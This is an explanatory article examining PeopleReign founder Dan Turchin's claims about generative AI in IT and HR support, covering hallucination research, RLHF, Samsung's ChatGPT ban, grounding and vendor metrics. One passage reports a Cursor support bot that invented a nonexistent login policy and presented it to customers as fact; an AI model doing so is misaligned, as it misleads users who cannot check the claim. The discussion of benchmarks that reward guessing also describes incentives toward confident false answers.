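# Dan Turchin on Generative AI Hype and Large Language Models in the Enterprise

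## Who Dan Turchin is and how he responded to ChatGPT

Dan Turchin is the founder and chief executive of PeopleReign, a software company in San Jose, California, that automates IT and HR support for employees of large companies. Since 2019 he has also hosted AI and the Future of Work, an interview podcast. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Turchin was already selling a workplace chatbot and had an audience for his views on AI at work. He has since written and spoken often about what systems like ChatGPT can and cannot do inside a company.

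ChatGPT is the best-known example of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content. It runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that its developers train on large amounts of text and that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a word. According to iSchools' *Carnegie Mellon University, Heinz College of Information Systems and Public Policy*, training on billions of pages captures the statistical patterns of language, and the model uses them to calculate which words are most likely to follow the words so far. The prediction itself doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination, and it usually reads as smoothly as a true one. For example, if an employee asks a chatbot how many days of unused leave she can carry into next year, and the chatbot has no access to her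 company's policy, it may well give her a definite number because leave policies usually contain one.

### From IT software to PeopleReign

Turchin has spent most of his career selling software to IT departments. He has Stanford degrees in industrial engineering and sociology and held early engineering jobs at Walt Disney, Accenture and Searchbutton, according to Goldin's *BigPanda Joins the Vendor Forum* (2016). In 2000 he co-founded Aeroprise, which he ran until BMC Software bought it. The sale was in 2010 according to Bytes and Banter's *Dan Turchin of PeopleReign* (2024), but in 2011 according to Mission Critical's *AccelOps names Dan Turchin as chief product officer*.

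He then worked on product strategy at ServiceNow, from 2011 to 2014 according to Zonebourse's *Dan Turchin*, an entry in a financial database. Large companies use ServiceNow's software to log and track requests for help, and PeopleReign's product now connects to it. He was next chief product officer at AccelOps, a security analytics company that is now part of Fortinet. In 2015 he became vice president of product at BigPanda, whose software groups related IT alerts.

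He next co-founded Astound, which sold an AI platform for employee service, the same business PeopleReign is in. According to ITChronicles, he was also Astound's chief product officer. He also ran InsightFinder, which detects anomalies in IT systems. His biographies put InsightFinder before PeopleReign, but the dates overlap. The Org's *Dan Turchin* lists him as PeopleReign's chief executive from September 2019, while according to Zonebourse, Turchin, Chue Moua and Matt Parker founded the company in 2020, a few months before he became a director of InsightFinder. By either date, PeopleReign is more than two years older than ChatGPT.

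According to the analyst firm Constellation Research, Turchin is also an angel investor (someone who puts personal money into young companies) in more than 30 "AI-first" companies. The Org lists him on the investment committees of Spike Ventures and Sterling Road. Neither Constellation's biography nor the one on AI and the Future of Work names the companies, so listeners cannot tell from them whether Turchin owns part of a guest's business.

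### One request, from question to closed ticket

Employee service is the help a company's IT and HR departments give its own staff. For example, an employee might want a week off in August but not know how many days of leave she has left. In a company without automation, she emails HR, and her email becomes a ticket, a logged request that a support worker must handle. Someone labels it as a leave question and sends it to the right queue, where it waits until a support worker opens it. The worker looks up her balance, writes back to ask for the dates, enters the request in the HR system and asks her manager to approve it. Once the manager agrees, the worker tells her and closes the ticket. This might take ten minutes of work, spread over two or three days.

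PeopleReign sells a virtual agent, software that answers or carries out employees' requests in conversation. An employee types a question about time off into Slack or Microsoft Teams, and the virtual agent finds her balance, asks for the dates, files the request and notifies her when it goes through. The industry calls this deflection, which means handling a request automatically so that it never becomes a ticket for the support desk. PeopleReign's *HR overview* calls the company's goal the "post-ticket world".

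When PeopleReign (2026) announced its summer release, it gave leave requests and password resets as simple cases, and onboarding new staff and offboarding leavers as harder ones. On the company's home page, *Meet the world’s smartest virtual agent for IT and HR employee service*, an unnamed chief information officer at a construction services company prefers the product to the firm's old bot because "it performs tasks rather than just answering questions". That difference matters to a buyer because if a bot only explains how to book leave, somebody still has to book it.

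Some requests go beyond what the software can do. If the employee wants to take the week as unpaid leave during her probation, a person probably has to decide. PeopleReign (2023) said the virtual agent should then bring in a live agent with the right skills, time zone and language, who picks up where the software stopped, without the employee being asked the same question twice. A support worker then closes the request, as one would have before.

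This division of labour is common in the industry. IBM's own HR virtual agent, AskHR, uses the same two tiers, with software answering routine questions and human advisers handling complicated ones. IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI* reports that AskHR handles more than 2.1 million employee conversations a year. PeopleReign claims that its specialisation sets it apart. In a white paper, it wrote that its product comes with more than five million HR and IT concepts, stored in ontologies (structured maps of terms and how they relate), which the product uses to classify an employee's problem and narrow it down.

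### What he gains if buyers distrust general chatbots

A company that wants to automate leave requests can build something on a general model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, or buy a specialised product from a vendor such as PeopleReign, Turchin's company. PeopleReign is likely to lose the sale if managers decide that the general model is good enough or that no AI is safe near employee data. It profits most if they believe that general chatbots are risky but a specialised one from a careful vendor is not.

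PeopleReign's marketing has promoted roughly that belief since early 2023. That March, the company drew on ChatGPT's appeal by offering employers "ChatGPT-like experiences" for their staff. By June, PeopleReign (2023) was describing what it had added to its platform the previous winter as "responsibly implemented generative AI". In December it introduced SupportGPT, which it called the world's first LLM dedicated to IT and HR. According to PeopleReign's *Introducing SupportGPT for employee service* (2023), the model let companies automate routine tasks "without risking hallucinations, IP infringement, or security breaches". Two years later, announcing a partnership with the software company Freshworks, PeopleReign (2025) dismissed most AI products for IT and HR as "thin wrappers", meaning products that add little to another company's language model.

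The claim about SupportGPT is the boldest of these and has the least evidence. The announcement contains no test results. As support, PeopleReign pointed to a virtual agent that cites its sources and a feature that monitors source documents for changes. Citations help readers catch wrong answers, and up-to-date documents remove one cause of them, but neither stops a model from giving a wrong answer based on a correct document.

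Turchin may still be right about general chatbots. He has worked around corporate help desks for well over a decade and has presumably watched many automation projects fail. But his company's press releases are not independent support for his claims, because both come from the same seller.

Some of the outside praise for the company comes from people with a stake in it. PeopleReign (2024) announced an investment from JC2 Ventures, the firm of former Cisco chief executive John Chambers, and The Conference Board's *John T. Chambers* also lists PeopleReign among his investments. On PeopleReign's home page, Chambers writes that the company "is leading the way". His endorsement appears with his JC2 title but doesn't mention the investment. He has also been a guest on the podcast, AI and the Future of Work, in an episode whose title disclosed the connection with the words "Investing in PeopleReign".

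### The Forbes essay and the first ChatGPT episodes

Turchin wrote an essay about generative AI for the Forbes Technology Council, a membership group for technology executives whose articles run on Forbes' website. PeopleReign introduced the essay to customers as his thoughts on "what it means to be human in the age of large language models".

Turchin opens the essay with something close to awe, recalling his first use of Waze, which he dates to 2007. He says it "was like seeing the future". The app combined navigation with machine learning and user reports. He writes that nobody could have explained everything it knew, or foreseen where AI would be less than two decades later. He sees generative AI as a future of the same kind, so hard to comprehend that people "should question everything we thought we knew about how the world works".

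Waze resembled an LLM in that it relied on information from many people and its users could not see how it chose a route. But a driver whom Waze sends into a traffic jam discovers the error within minutes, while the employee with the invented leave allowance may not discover it until her manager turns down her holiday request.

The podcast took up ChatGPT in early 2023. Podknife's *Bob Rogers, AI expert, physicist, author, and CEO of Oii.ai* (2023) dates Turchin's interview with Rogers to 27 March, four days after PeopleReign announced its "ChatGPT-like experiences". Rogers began his career as a physicist, using neural networks to measure activity near black holes, and now runs Oii.ai, which automates supply chain design. He had just co-written a book with ChatGPT. The talking points in AI and the Future of Work's *Bob Rogers, AI expert, physicist, author, and CEO of Oii.ai* include what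 surprised him when he tested the chatbot's limits, how OpenAI trained it "to be nice", and "Why ChatGPT spews credible nonsense". The last is a fair lay description of hallucination. Turchin was evidently willing to advertise the episode with it, but it comes from an unsigned list under Rogers's name, so it would be a mistake to quote it as Turchin's.

Turchin's own voice is clearer in a later 2023 episode with Christopher Penn of the consultancy TrustInsights.ai. In the introduction to AI and the Future of Work's *Christopher Penn, co-founder and Chief Data Scientist at TrustInsights.ai*, Turchin writes in the first person that Penn produces "one of the few newsletters I read weekly". He praises Penn, along with recent guests such as Pradeep Menon of Microsoft, for going beyond soundbites, and says that Penn often backs unpopular opinions with data. The introduction then lists Penn's predictions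 for how all enterprise software will incorporate generative AI, his views on the right way to remove bias and hate speech from LLMs, and why he thinks the open letter calling for a pause in AI development was "dumb". Turchin's praise for the newsletter doesn't mean he agrees about the letter. Below the references, the page now advertises a PeopleReign event, with a free benchmarking report ("$499 value") for attendees.

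By the autumn, generative AI was a regular subject. The episodes PodM8 lists for September and October 2023 include one with May Habib, chief executive of the AI writing company Writer, on LLMs, and one with the investor Tim Guleri on which generative AI companies he wanted to fund.

### Reading the podcast as evidence

The show's numbered episodes had reached 413 by November 2026, according to PeopleReign's *AI and the Future of Work*. Totals vary, and the show's description on AI and the Future of Work gives more than 450 episodes, while the feed below it lists 382. People other than Turchin do most of the talking in these episodes.

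In episode 400 of AI and the Future of Work, *Wade Foster, Zapier CEO*, the timestamps give Turchin roughly the first six minutes. He welcomes listeners, presents an "AI fun fact" about whether AI agents will finish off conventional business software, and introduces the guest. He then interviews Foster for about half an hour. The written notes credit the arguments to Foster, as in "Why Wade says culture, not tooling, is the real constraint". The introductions, fun facts and questions are therefore evidence about Turchin, while the answers and most of the talking points are evidence about his guests. The fun facts often start from a published article, so the choice of story and the commentary are Turchin's but the reporting is someone else's. His questions show what he thinks is worth asking but reveal little about what he believes.

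Turchin's guests also disagree with one another, so their opinions would not form one position even if they were all credited to him. In episode 404, Ilan Peleg, who sells software for finding faults in running programs, argued that AI becomes reliable through evidence, not bigger models. In another 2026 episode, the neuroscientist David Eagleman linked hallucinations to the way creative minds form hypotheses. Peleg treats made-up output as a defect to engineer away, while Eagleman sees some use in it, provided that someone tests the results.

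Turchin also chooses the guests, and many of them run companies that sell AI or workplace software. Some have commercial ties to PeopleReign. Johanna Jackman, the head of HR at its partner Freshworks, appeared in episode 410, and the notes to that episode and several around it promote Freshworks. Ben Brennan, a former guest, was PeopleReign's head of user experience by December 2023 and gave the admiring quote in the SupportGPT announcement.

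Turchin's selection of guests matters most in episodes that summarize the show's lessons. Episode 365 of AI and the Future of Work, a retrospective on what "we've learned" from 364 conversations, featured eight past guests and listed "How AI amplifies human capability rather than replacing it" among its lessons. Because Turchin had originally picked these guests, their agreement is weak evidence about the future of work, though it is a good indication of what he wants listeners to take away.

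He held much the same view before ChatGPT existed. In August 2022 Brennan, then running a company called QSTAC, hosted for a day and interviewed Turchin, so this is one of the few episodes in which Turchin answers the questions. In the notes to PeopleReign's *Turn the tables* (2022), his vision is to augment human intelligence with machine intelligence and to give "the next billion employees back an hour a day". ChatGPT came out three months later, so Turchin had settled on what AI should do for office workers before he had to decide whether to trust an LLM to do it.

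## Hallucination, data leaks and the case for answering from company documents

In 2023 Turchin put his doubts about LLMs to Pradeep Menon, a chief technology officer at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. Menon worked in Singapore, where he helped start-ups adopt Microsoft's technology. Turchin had invited him after reading his blog post on the transformer, the design behind LLMs such as GPT-4. In the AI and the Future of Work episode *Pradeep Menon, CTO at Microsoft's digital natives division in APAC, demystifies ChatGPT*, Turchin names two major limitations of that design. Because a model is "just predicting the best next word", he says, it can invent facts and copy bias from its training data. In HR, for example, a chatbot might tell a new father he gets less leave than his employer offers, because most of its training text assumes that mothers take the time off.

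Menon accepted that there were risks and named others, including weak security and the difficulty of explaining how a model arrives at its output. He thought the opportunities outweighed the risks, provided people treat what a chatbot writes as a draft and check it.

### Whether human feedback can change a large model

Turchin was also sceptical of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training that rewards the kinds of answers people rate highly. GPT-4 might have a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and he found it hard to believe that any amount of feedback could "make a dent" in a model that large. Menon replied that people grade the chatbot's responses from 0 to 5, that good grades earn a reward and bad ones a penalty, and that a reward model automates the process. His description is roughly right, but it doesn't explain how feedback could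 change so large a model.

A year earlier, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 requests. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the comparisons to train a smaller program, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 more requests, the reward model scored each answer, and the researchers trained the language model to give answers that scored well. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the version trained on the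 contractors' examples.

The reward model extends people's judgments to answers that nobody has read, so they don't need to grade enough answers to cover a trillion parameters. Training the largest InstructGPT took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the method as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, and said it could teach the model little that was new.

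It still made a large difference. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, such as summaries, GPT-3's answers contained made-up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT's 21%.

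OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the version trained only on the contractors' examples, and 17.2% for the finished InstructGPT. Training on examples therefore lowered the rate, and the reward stage raised it part of the way back. This may be because the contractors put helpfulness first when they ranked answers for training, and truthfulness first only in the final tests. InstructGPT also tended to answer questions as if their false premises were true. When the researchers asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories before adding that there was no hard scientific evidence for any of them.

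Turchin was therefore wrong about accuracy, even on evidence from 2022. His doubt about bias, the other limitation he named, has better support. Ouyang and colleagues found no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two standard tests of bias, and when they told the model to be respectful, its bias scores got worse.

### Why models still guess

Models have improved much since InstructGPT, but they still make up facts. In May 2025 a researcher asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce an explanation of hallucination that differs from Turchin's.

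Their argument starts with a simpler task, in which a program sees a mixture of valid statements and errors, half of each, and has to say which is which. Any language model can do this task if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of errors when it writes is at least about twice its rate of errors when it sorts:

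err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is its error rate on the sorting task ("is it valid"). |V| and |E| are the numbers of possible valid and wrong statements. The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match its training data and is usually small after the first stage of training. A birthday has 364 wrong answers for each right one, so the middle term is small too. That leaves the sorting error, which is large for birthdays because no pattern in the data separates the true date from the false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contains no mistakes.

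A company's leave allowance, like a person's birthday, can't be worked out from a general rule, and it probably appears at most once in the public text used to train a model.

The proof covers any model that learns to match the distribution of its training text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. Kalai and colleagues also point out that "any human speaker produces one word at a time." Language models do write false sentences by predicting the next word, but Turchin goes too far in treating that as the cause.

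RLHF and similar methods reduce these errors but don't eliminate them, and the researchers blame the way developers test their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that says "I don't know" when unsure. They propose telling the model that it loses points for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns one point and an error loses nine, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, which has an interest in blaming the field's tests rather than its own products, but anyone can check the proof.

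The paper also argues that hallucination is not inevitable. A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, and replies "I don't know" to anything else, never hallucinates, though it is far less useful than ChatGPT.

### Samsung's ban and its reversal

At the start of the Menon episode, Turchin had raised a different danger, company data leaking through a chatbot. He said Samsung had banned ChatGPT for all of its nearly 300,000 employees after engineers leaked code while using it as a coding assistant.

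Samsung's ban on ChatGPT and other AI tools was limited in scope. The memo announcing it went to staff at one of the company's biggest divisions, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung Bans Staff’s AI Use After Spotting ChatGPT Data Leak* (2023). KED Global's *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* identifies it as the DX division, which makes appliances and other devices, and quotes Samsung describing the restriction as temporary. An engineer had pasted internal source code into ChatGPT to check it for errors. Samsung feared that text sent to such services would be stored on outside servers, where it would be hard to retrieve or delete, and might reach other users. In an internal survey reported by The Japan Times (2023), 65% of respondents thought the tools posed a security risk. In the memo, Samsung also threatened to dismiss people who misused ChatGPT, according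 to Gordon's *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (2023).

The leak would have been just as bad even if ChatGPT had corrected the engineer's code perfectly. A company prevents leaks by controlling where its data goes and what the supplier may do with it, not by using a more accurate model.

Samsung has since changed its policy. In June 2026 the same DX division began to allow ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude, according to Nam's *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). The chip-making division had not yet set a date, and Nam wrote that the company would keep its in-house AI, Gauss, because it connects to internal systems. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) announced access for every Samsung Electronics employee in Korea and all DX staff worldwide. Samsung,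 Turchin's cautionary example, is now one of OpenAI's largest business customers. The security worries that justified caution in 2023 are now a weaker reason to avoid the big suppliers altogether.

### Answers from the customer's own documents

Six weeks after Samsung's ban, PeopleReign offered employers a way to use generative AI that it said avoided both risks. Turchin, who was selling the product, said in the company's summer release that every organization wanted to answer IT and HR questions from its own data "without the risks of LLMs from OpenAI, Google, or Microsoft" (PeopleReign, 2023). He said that PeopleReign had extended its responsible practices to generative AI "to eliminate those risks".

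The remedy is a form of grounding, which means making a model answer from supplied documents, and usually link to them, instead of relying on its training alone. Menon had described how Microsoft's Bing did this, and Turchin told him, "I love that concept of grounding".

PeopleReign's version prepares answers before employees ask for them. An administrator gives the software a set of documents, such as PDFs or a SharePoint folder, and an LLM identifies the questions the documents answer and how employees are likely to ask them. The software stores these as requests and replies, which the administrator can filter and edit in bulk. In a blog post about the release, PeopleReign said it used private connections to LLMs so that customers' documents would not become training data for someone else's model. This addresses the kind of worry Samsung had, although the documents still have to reach a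 model.

Suppose an employee asks how much paid parental leave she can take, and her company gives 16 weeks. A general chatbot with no access to the policy might say 12, a number common in American writing about leave. Fine-tuning the model would be a poor fix, because the leave allowance is a piece of knowledge. Menon told Turchin that developers should fine-tune a model to teach it a new task, not new knowledge.

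With grounding, the software finds the passage in the HR handbook that gives 16 weeks, and the virtual agent replies with that number and a link to the handbook so the employee can check it. This is a big improvement, and it will usually be enough for a question with one clear answer in one current document.

Now suppose the company raised the allowance from 10 weeks to 16 in January, but the old handbook is still in the folder. The virtual agent replies that she has 10 weeks and links to the page that says so. It hasn't invented anything, but its answer is six weeks short, and the link makes the error more convincing. The document monitoring that PeopleReign added in December 2023 should help once someone revises or retires the old handbook, but not if HR announced the change by email and nobody updated the file.

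Even an up-to-date handbook may have separate rules for birth parents, partners and staff in different countries. If the employee doesn't say which of these apply to her, a good virtual agent would ask, because otherwise it could accurately quote a rule meant for somebody else.

### How much of the risk grounding removes

"Eliminate" is too strong. The release contains no error rate, and in the blog post PeopleReign claimed only that restricting the model to company documents "mitigates the impact" of hallucinations and bias.

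"Mitigates" fits the evidence much better. According to Kalai and colleagues, several studies have found that giving models a search tool reduces hallucinations, but a model that has learned to guess may still do so when the search is inconclusive. Models can also misread text they are given. InstructGPT's 21% error rate came from tasks that supplied the source text, though that figure is far too old to predict how often a current product goes wrong.

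PeopleReign could get closer to "eliminate" if its virtual agent used only replies that a person had approved and passed every other question to the support desk. It would then resemble the database that never hallucinates. The agent could still pick the wrong reply, and more requests would become tickets, which customers pay PeopleReign to avoid. A buyer could measure the trade-off by running a few hundred old tickets through the product, including some that no document answers, and counting the wrong answers and the handovers.

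### Who is responsible for a wrong answer

Turchin asked Menon who is responsible when an LLM's output causes harm, the user who trusted it or the vendor that trained the model. Menon called this an open question but favored holding the user responsible. He compared a chatbot to a Google search, where the person who acts on a bad result is mainly to blame.

The comparison works for Menon's own use of ChatGPT, since he used it to write blog posts faster, then checked them and published them under his name. It works badly for employee service because the question leaves out the employer, which chose the virtual agent and gave it to its staff. An employee who asks about her leave is asking her company and has no particular reason to treat the reply as a draft.

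In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, wrote to customer support because they were being logged out when they switched devices. "Sam" emailed back that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was a bot and that there was no such policy. News of the reply spread among developers, and some said they were cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company behind Cursor, apologised and said the company was investigating a bug.

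It isn't clear from the report whether Sam was working from company documents, so the case is not evidence that grounding fails. It does show that caution gives users little protection when the invented fact is a company's policy, because the customers could check only by asking the company, which they had just done. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, drew the opposite conclusion from Menon's, writing that AI can't take responsibility for its mistakes, so the responsibility falls on the leaders who deploy it.

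By November 2025, Turchin's public advice had become more cautious than his 2023 press release. In UC Today's *The AI Risk Mitigation Playbook for IT Leaders* (2025), he says that organizations are keeping models like ChatGPT away from corporate data and setting up teams from IT, legal and security to track where data goes. He tells buyers to trust only vendors with strong guardrails, such as automatic removal of personal details and limits on who can see what. He also wants employees to have "safe places" to disclose how they use AI. That seems a better way to find out that someone has pasted source code into a chatbot than Samsung's threat of dismissal.

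On accuracy, he now advises people to "Assume that AI will make mistakes" and to review its output more vigilantly. This advice is hard to reconcile with the claim that a product eliminates the risks, and it is much closer to what the research supports. But getting people to review the output is difficult. In the same article, Ray Eitel-Porter, who co-wrote *Governing the Machine*, warns that people rely on AI more blindly as it becomes more accurate. An employee who has had twenty correct answers from a virtual agent probably won't open the link to check the twenty-first, and if she does, she still has to notice that the handbook is last year's.

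## How he separates hype from value

A virtual agent that is sometimes wrong can still be worth having if it saves more time than its mistakes waste. Turchin also measures value in time. In an article about PeopleReign's latest summer release, Turchin (2026) wrote that people ask the wrong question about AI when they ask how much it can do on its own or how it performs on "arbitrary benchmarks". He wants it to give employees back hours for work they enjoy. One of his examples is a marketer who spends her morning on benefits enrolment instead of the work she was hired to do. He also recalls a woman at a customer event who hugged him after telling him that, for the first time in years, she had not been late to her child's soccer game. He writes that he thinks about this "more than any dashboard".

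Time saved is a good standard, because a model can top a benchmark without saving anyone time. PeopleReign's marketing adds three others: fewer tickets, a lower cost per ticket and better service. Tickets and costs are easier to count than hours saved, but they measure the support desk's performance, which can improve even as employees find it harder to get help. If a company hides the phone number for HR, tickets and costs fall, but its employees spend longer looking for help.

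### The "thin wrappers" charge

PeopleReign also considers most AI products for IT and HR to be hype. It called them "thin wrappers" around LLMs in August 2025, when it announced a partnership with the reseller Technology Partners (PeopleReign, 2025), and again that November. Both statements were the company's and not quotes from Turchin, whose own quote in the August release is about the partner's integrity.

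The thinnest wrapper would be a chat window that sends an employee's question to OpenAI's model with a few instructions and displays the reply. PeopleReign says its product automates thousands of common requests and comes connected to the major workflow systems. It also sells tools that route requests to the right support worker, suggest what the worker should do next and survey employees about the service.

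The charge has some independent support. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), a study of Danish workplaces, notes that employers' customised chatbots were often "thin wrappers" around OpenAI's products. But those were in-house chatbots, not products that compete with PeopleReign's.

PeopleReign's virtual agent can't have started as a wrapper around ChatGPT. Software Engineering Daily (2021) interviewed Turchin about it more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when it already handled some requests and passed others to people. But that history is little evidence of what the product adds today. Recognising that "my laptop won't connect" is a network problem may have taken specialist software in 2021, but a general model can now do it unaided.

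A buyer can most directly test a vendor's product by giving a general model the same documents and system connections, then running the same old tickets through both. If the general model solves nearly as many, the vendor isn't adding much. A quicker check is to ask the product to book a week's leave in a test copy of the HR system, then see whether the balance changes and the manager receives the request. The buyer could also have two employees with different access rights ask the same question about pay. PeopleReign's fall 2025 release added a setting that limits ServiceNow searches to documents the employee may read, so a customer would want to check that it is on. Since PeopleReign billed SupportGPT as an LLM dedicated to IT and HR, a buyer could also ask whether the company trained the model itself or adapted someone else's.

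Buyers can increasingly build software themselves instead of buying it. McKinsey's survey report *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with AI coding tools. A thin wrapper is presumably among the easiest products to replace this way.

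Still, a thin wrapper can be a good purchase. If it resets passwords as quickly as PeopleReign's product and costs half as much, it is the better product for that job. Turchin's own standard is what employees get back, and they have no reason to care how much of the software the vendor wrote.

### PeopleReign's figures

PeopleReign has given figures for most of its claims. These figures appear in Turchin's article, in press releases such as PeopleReign's *Industry-leading AI platform for employee service gets smarter* (2024), and in an undated post, PeopleReign's *Dan Turchin on the HMG Strategy Dallas Advisory Board meeting*. Another figure comes from a customer whom PeopleReign (2025) quoted when it announced its fall release. TechIntelPro's *PeopleReign Fall 2025* (2025) dates the announcement to 12 September.

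| Date | Figures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 65% fewer tickets | PeopleReign, press release |
| August 2025 | 65% fewer tickets and cases, 90% lower cost per issue | PeopleReign, press release |
| September 2025 | 23% more tickets deflected | Unnamed Fortune 500 chief information officer, quoted by PeopleReign |
| Mid-2026 | Four to six hours a week returned to every user | Turchin, article |
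| Undated | Four to six hours a week returned to every employee at "the best organizations", 70% fewer calls, 90% lower cost per ticket | PeopleReign, company post |

None of these figures comes with a method or customer data. PeopleReign doesn't say how many customers it measured, over what period, or how many tickets they had before and after. The chief information officer's 23% is also hard to interpret without the company's total number of tickets. If a virtual agent used to deflect 1,000 tickets a month, it would now deflect 1,230, which could be most of the company's tickets or very few.

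Turchin's claim about hours saved is the hardest to believe. Before ChatGPT existed, he wanted to give employees back an hour a day, or five hours a week, which is the middle of the range he now reports as a result. The product may have achieved exactly what he had hoped, but savings would surely vary a lot between someone who uses it daily and someone who asks it one question a month.

Four hours a week is about 17 hours a month. An employee who files one ticket a month can't save 17 hours on it, because she keeps working during the two days she waits for HR to reply. To save that much, she would have to use the virtual agent for many other tasks, such as finding documents. In June 2025 PeopleReign (2025) claimed that its search of SharePoint, Microsoft's document system, was four times faster than SharePoint's own. But if results appear in one second instead of four, she saves only three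 seconds a search.

### What a 65% cut in tickets is worth

Suppose a company's support staff handle 10,000 tickets a month at $20 each, which costs $200,000. The company buys a virtual agent that automates 65% of the tickets at $2 each. (The 65% is PeopleReign's figure, and the other inputs are invented.) The software handles 6,500 tickets for $13,000, staff handle the other 3,500 for $70,000, and the monthly bill falls to $83,000.

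An automated request now costs 90% less than before, which matches PeopleReign's figure. But the average request costs $8.30, only 58.5% less. PeopleReign doesn't explain whether its 90% refers to automated requests or to the average across all requests. At these prices, the average would fall by 90% only if the software handled every request.

Now suppose that a fifth of the automated requests come back to staff because, for example, the virtual agent quoted last year's leave allowance or the new password didn't work. Staff handle another 1,300 tickets at a cost of $26,000, which brings the bill to $109,000. If the company counts every request that the software closed, its deflection rate is still 65%, although the software solved 52% of requests.

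The company is still $91,000 better off than it was without the virtual agent, so its finance department may see nothing wrong. 90% of the automated requests would have to come back before the savings disappeared. A virtual agent that failed half the time would still look like a success in the support budget. Employees who gave up would make it look even better, because they would cost the support desk nothing.

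Turchin seems to see the problem, since he ends his 2026 article by saying that the goal is "better resolution", not more interaction. His company's marketing is less consistent. In November 2025 PeopleReign (2025) promoted a feature that suggests three popular actions at the start of a conversation, saying it would increase "user engagement and deflection rates". A month earlier it publicised praise from the industry analyst Roy Atkinson for Deflection Genius, its tool for finding out why the virtual agent fails. According to PeopleReign's *Industry analyst praises Deflection Genius for bringing clarity to virtual agent performance*, Atkinson admitted that he was "not particularly fond" of the word deflection and cared about reducing the effort and time it takes to resolve an issue.

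### The Helpfulness Score

PeopleReign introduced its own measure of resolution, the Helpfulness Score, in the fall 2025 release. An AI system scores each conversation topic from 0 to 10 based on how effectively the virtual agent resolved the employee's request. A score of 0 to 4 means "Needs Attention", 5 to 7 "Somewhat Helpful" and 8 to 10 "Very Helpful".

Having AI score conversations is better than counting deflected tickets, since a conversation that ends without a ticket can still get a 3. But PeopleReign didn't explain how the AI assigns scores or whether anyone had compared them with what happened to employees afterwards. If the virtual agent politely quotes last year's leave allowance and the employee says "thanks", the conversation looks very helpful even though the answer is out of date.

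An experiment at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba shows that a pleasant conversation does not necessarily mean a solved problem. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some human support agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and proposed a solution. The agents could use, change or ignore its drafts. Those with the assistant finished chats faster and got higher customer ratings, but it had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same issue within three days.

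A PeopleReign customer could run the same three-day check on conversations that score 8 or more. PeopleReign's home page offers a "100% success guarantee", and a buyer could ask to have both the guarantee and the check written into the contract, with success defined as requests that don't come back.

### Time and profit in outside studies

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that LLMs help with support work. It covers 5,172 customer support agents at a large business software firm. The firm introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't have it yet. Those with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled resolved 30% more. The most skilled became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

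A person stayed in charge of every conversation in that study, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress, so it is better evidence for PeopleReign's tools for support workers than for the company's claims about deflection. In the invented company, if staff time accounts for the whole cost, resolving 15% more issues per hour would cut the $200,000 bill to about $174,000, while PeopleReign's 65% figure would cut it to $83,000. Current models should do better than GPT-3, but nobody can infer the larger saving from this study.

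The Danish study is a closer comparison for time saved by ordinary employees. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that included HR and IT support. Chatbot users reported saving an average of 25 minutes on each day they used one, but the typical user did so only every third or fourth day. Their savings came to 2.8% of working hours, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. Marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbot use saved the most, at 6.8%.

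Turchin's four to six hours would be 10–15% of that week, roughly four or five times the Danish average. Chatbots have improved since 2024, so users probably save more time now. But PeopleReign's virtual agent should save a marketer less time than ChatGPT. She can use ChatGPT for her main work, while the agent helps with paperwork and IT trouble, which take up much less of her week.

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a revised version of the study, found that 19% of workers reported saving more than an hour a day in workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, supplied a chatbot and trained people to use it. That makes Turchin's range believable for perhaps one worker in five under the best conditions, but not for every user.

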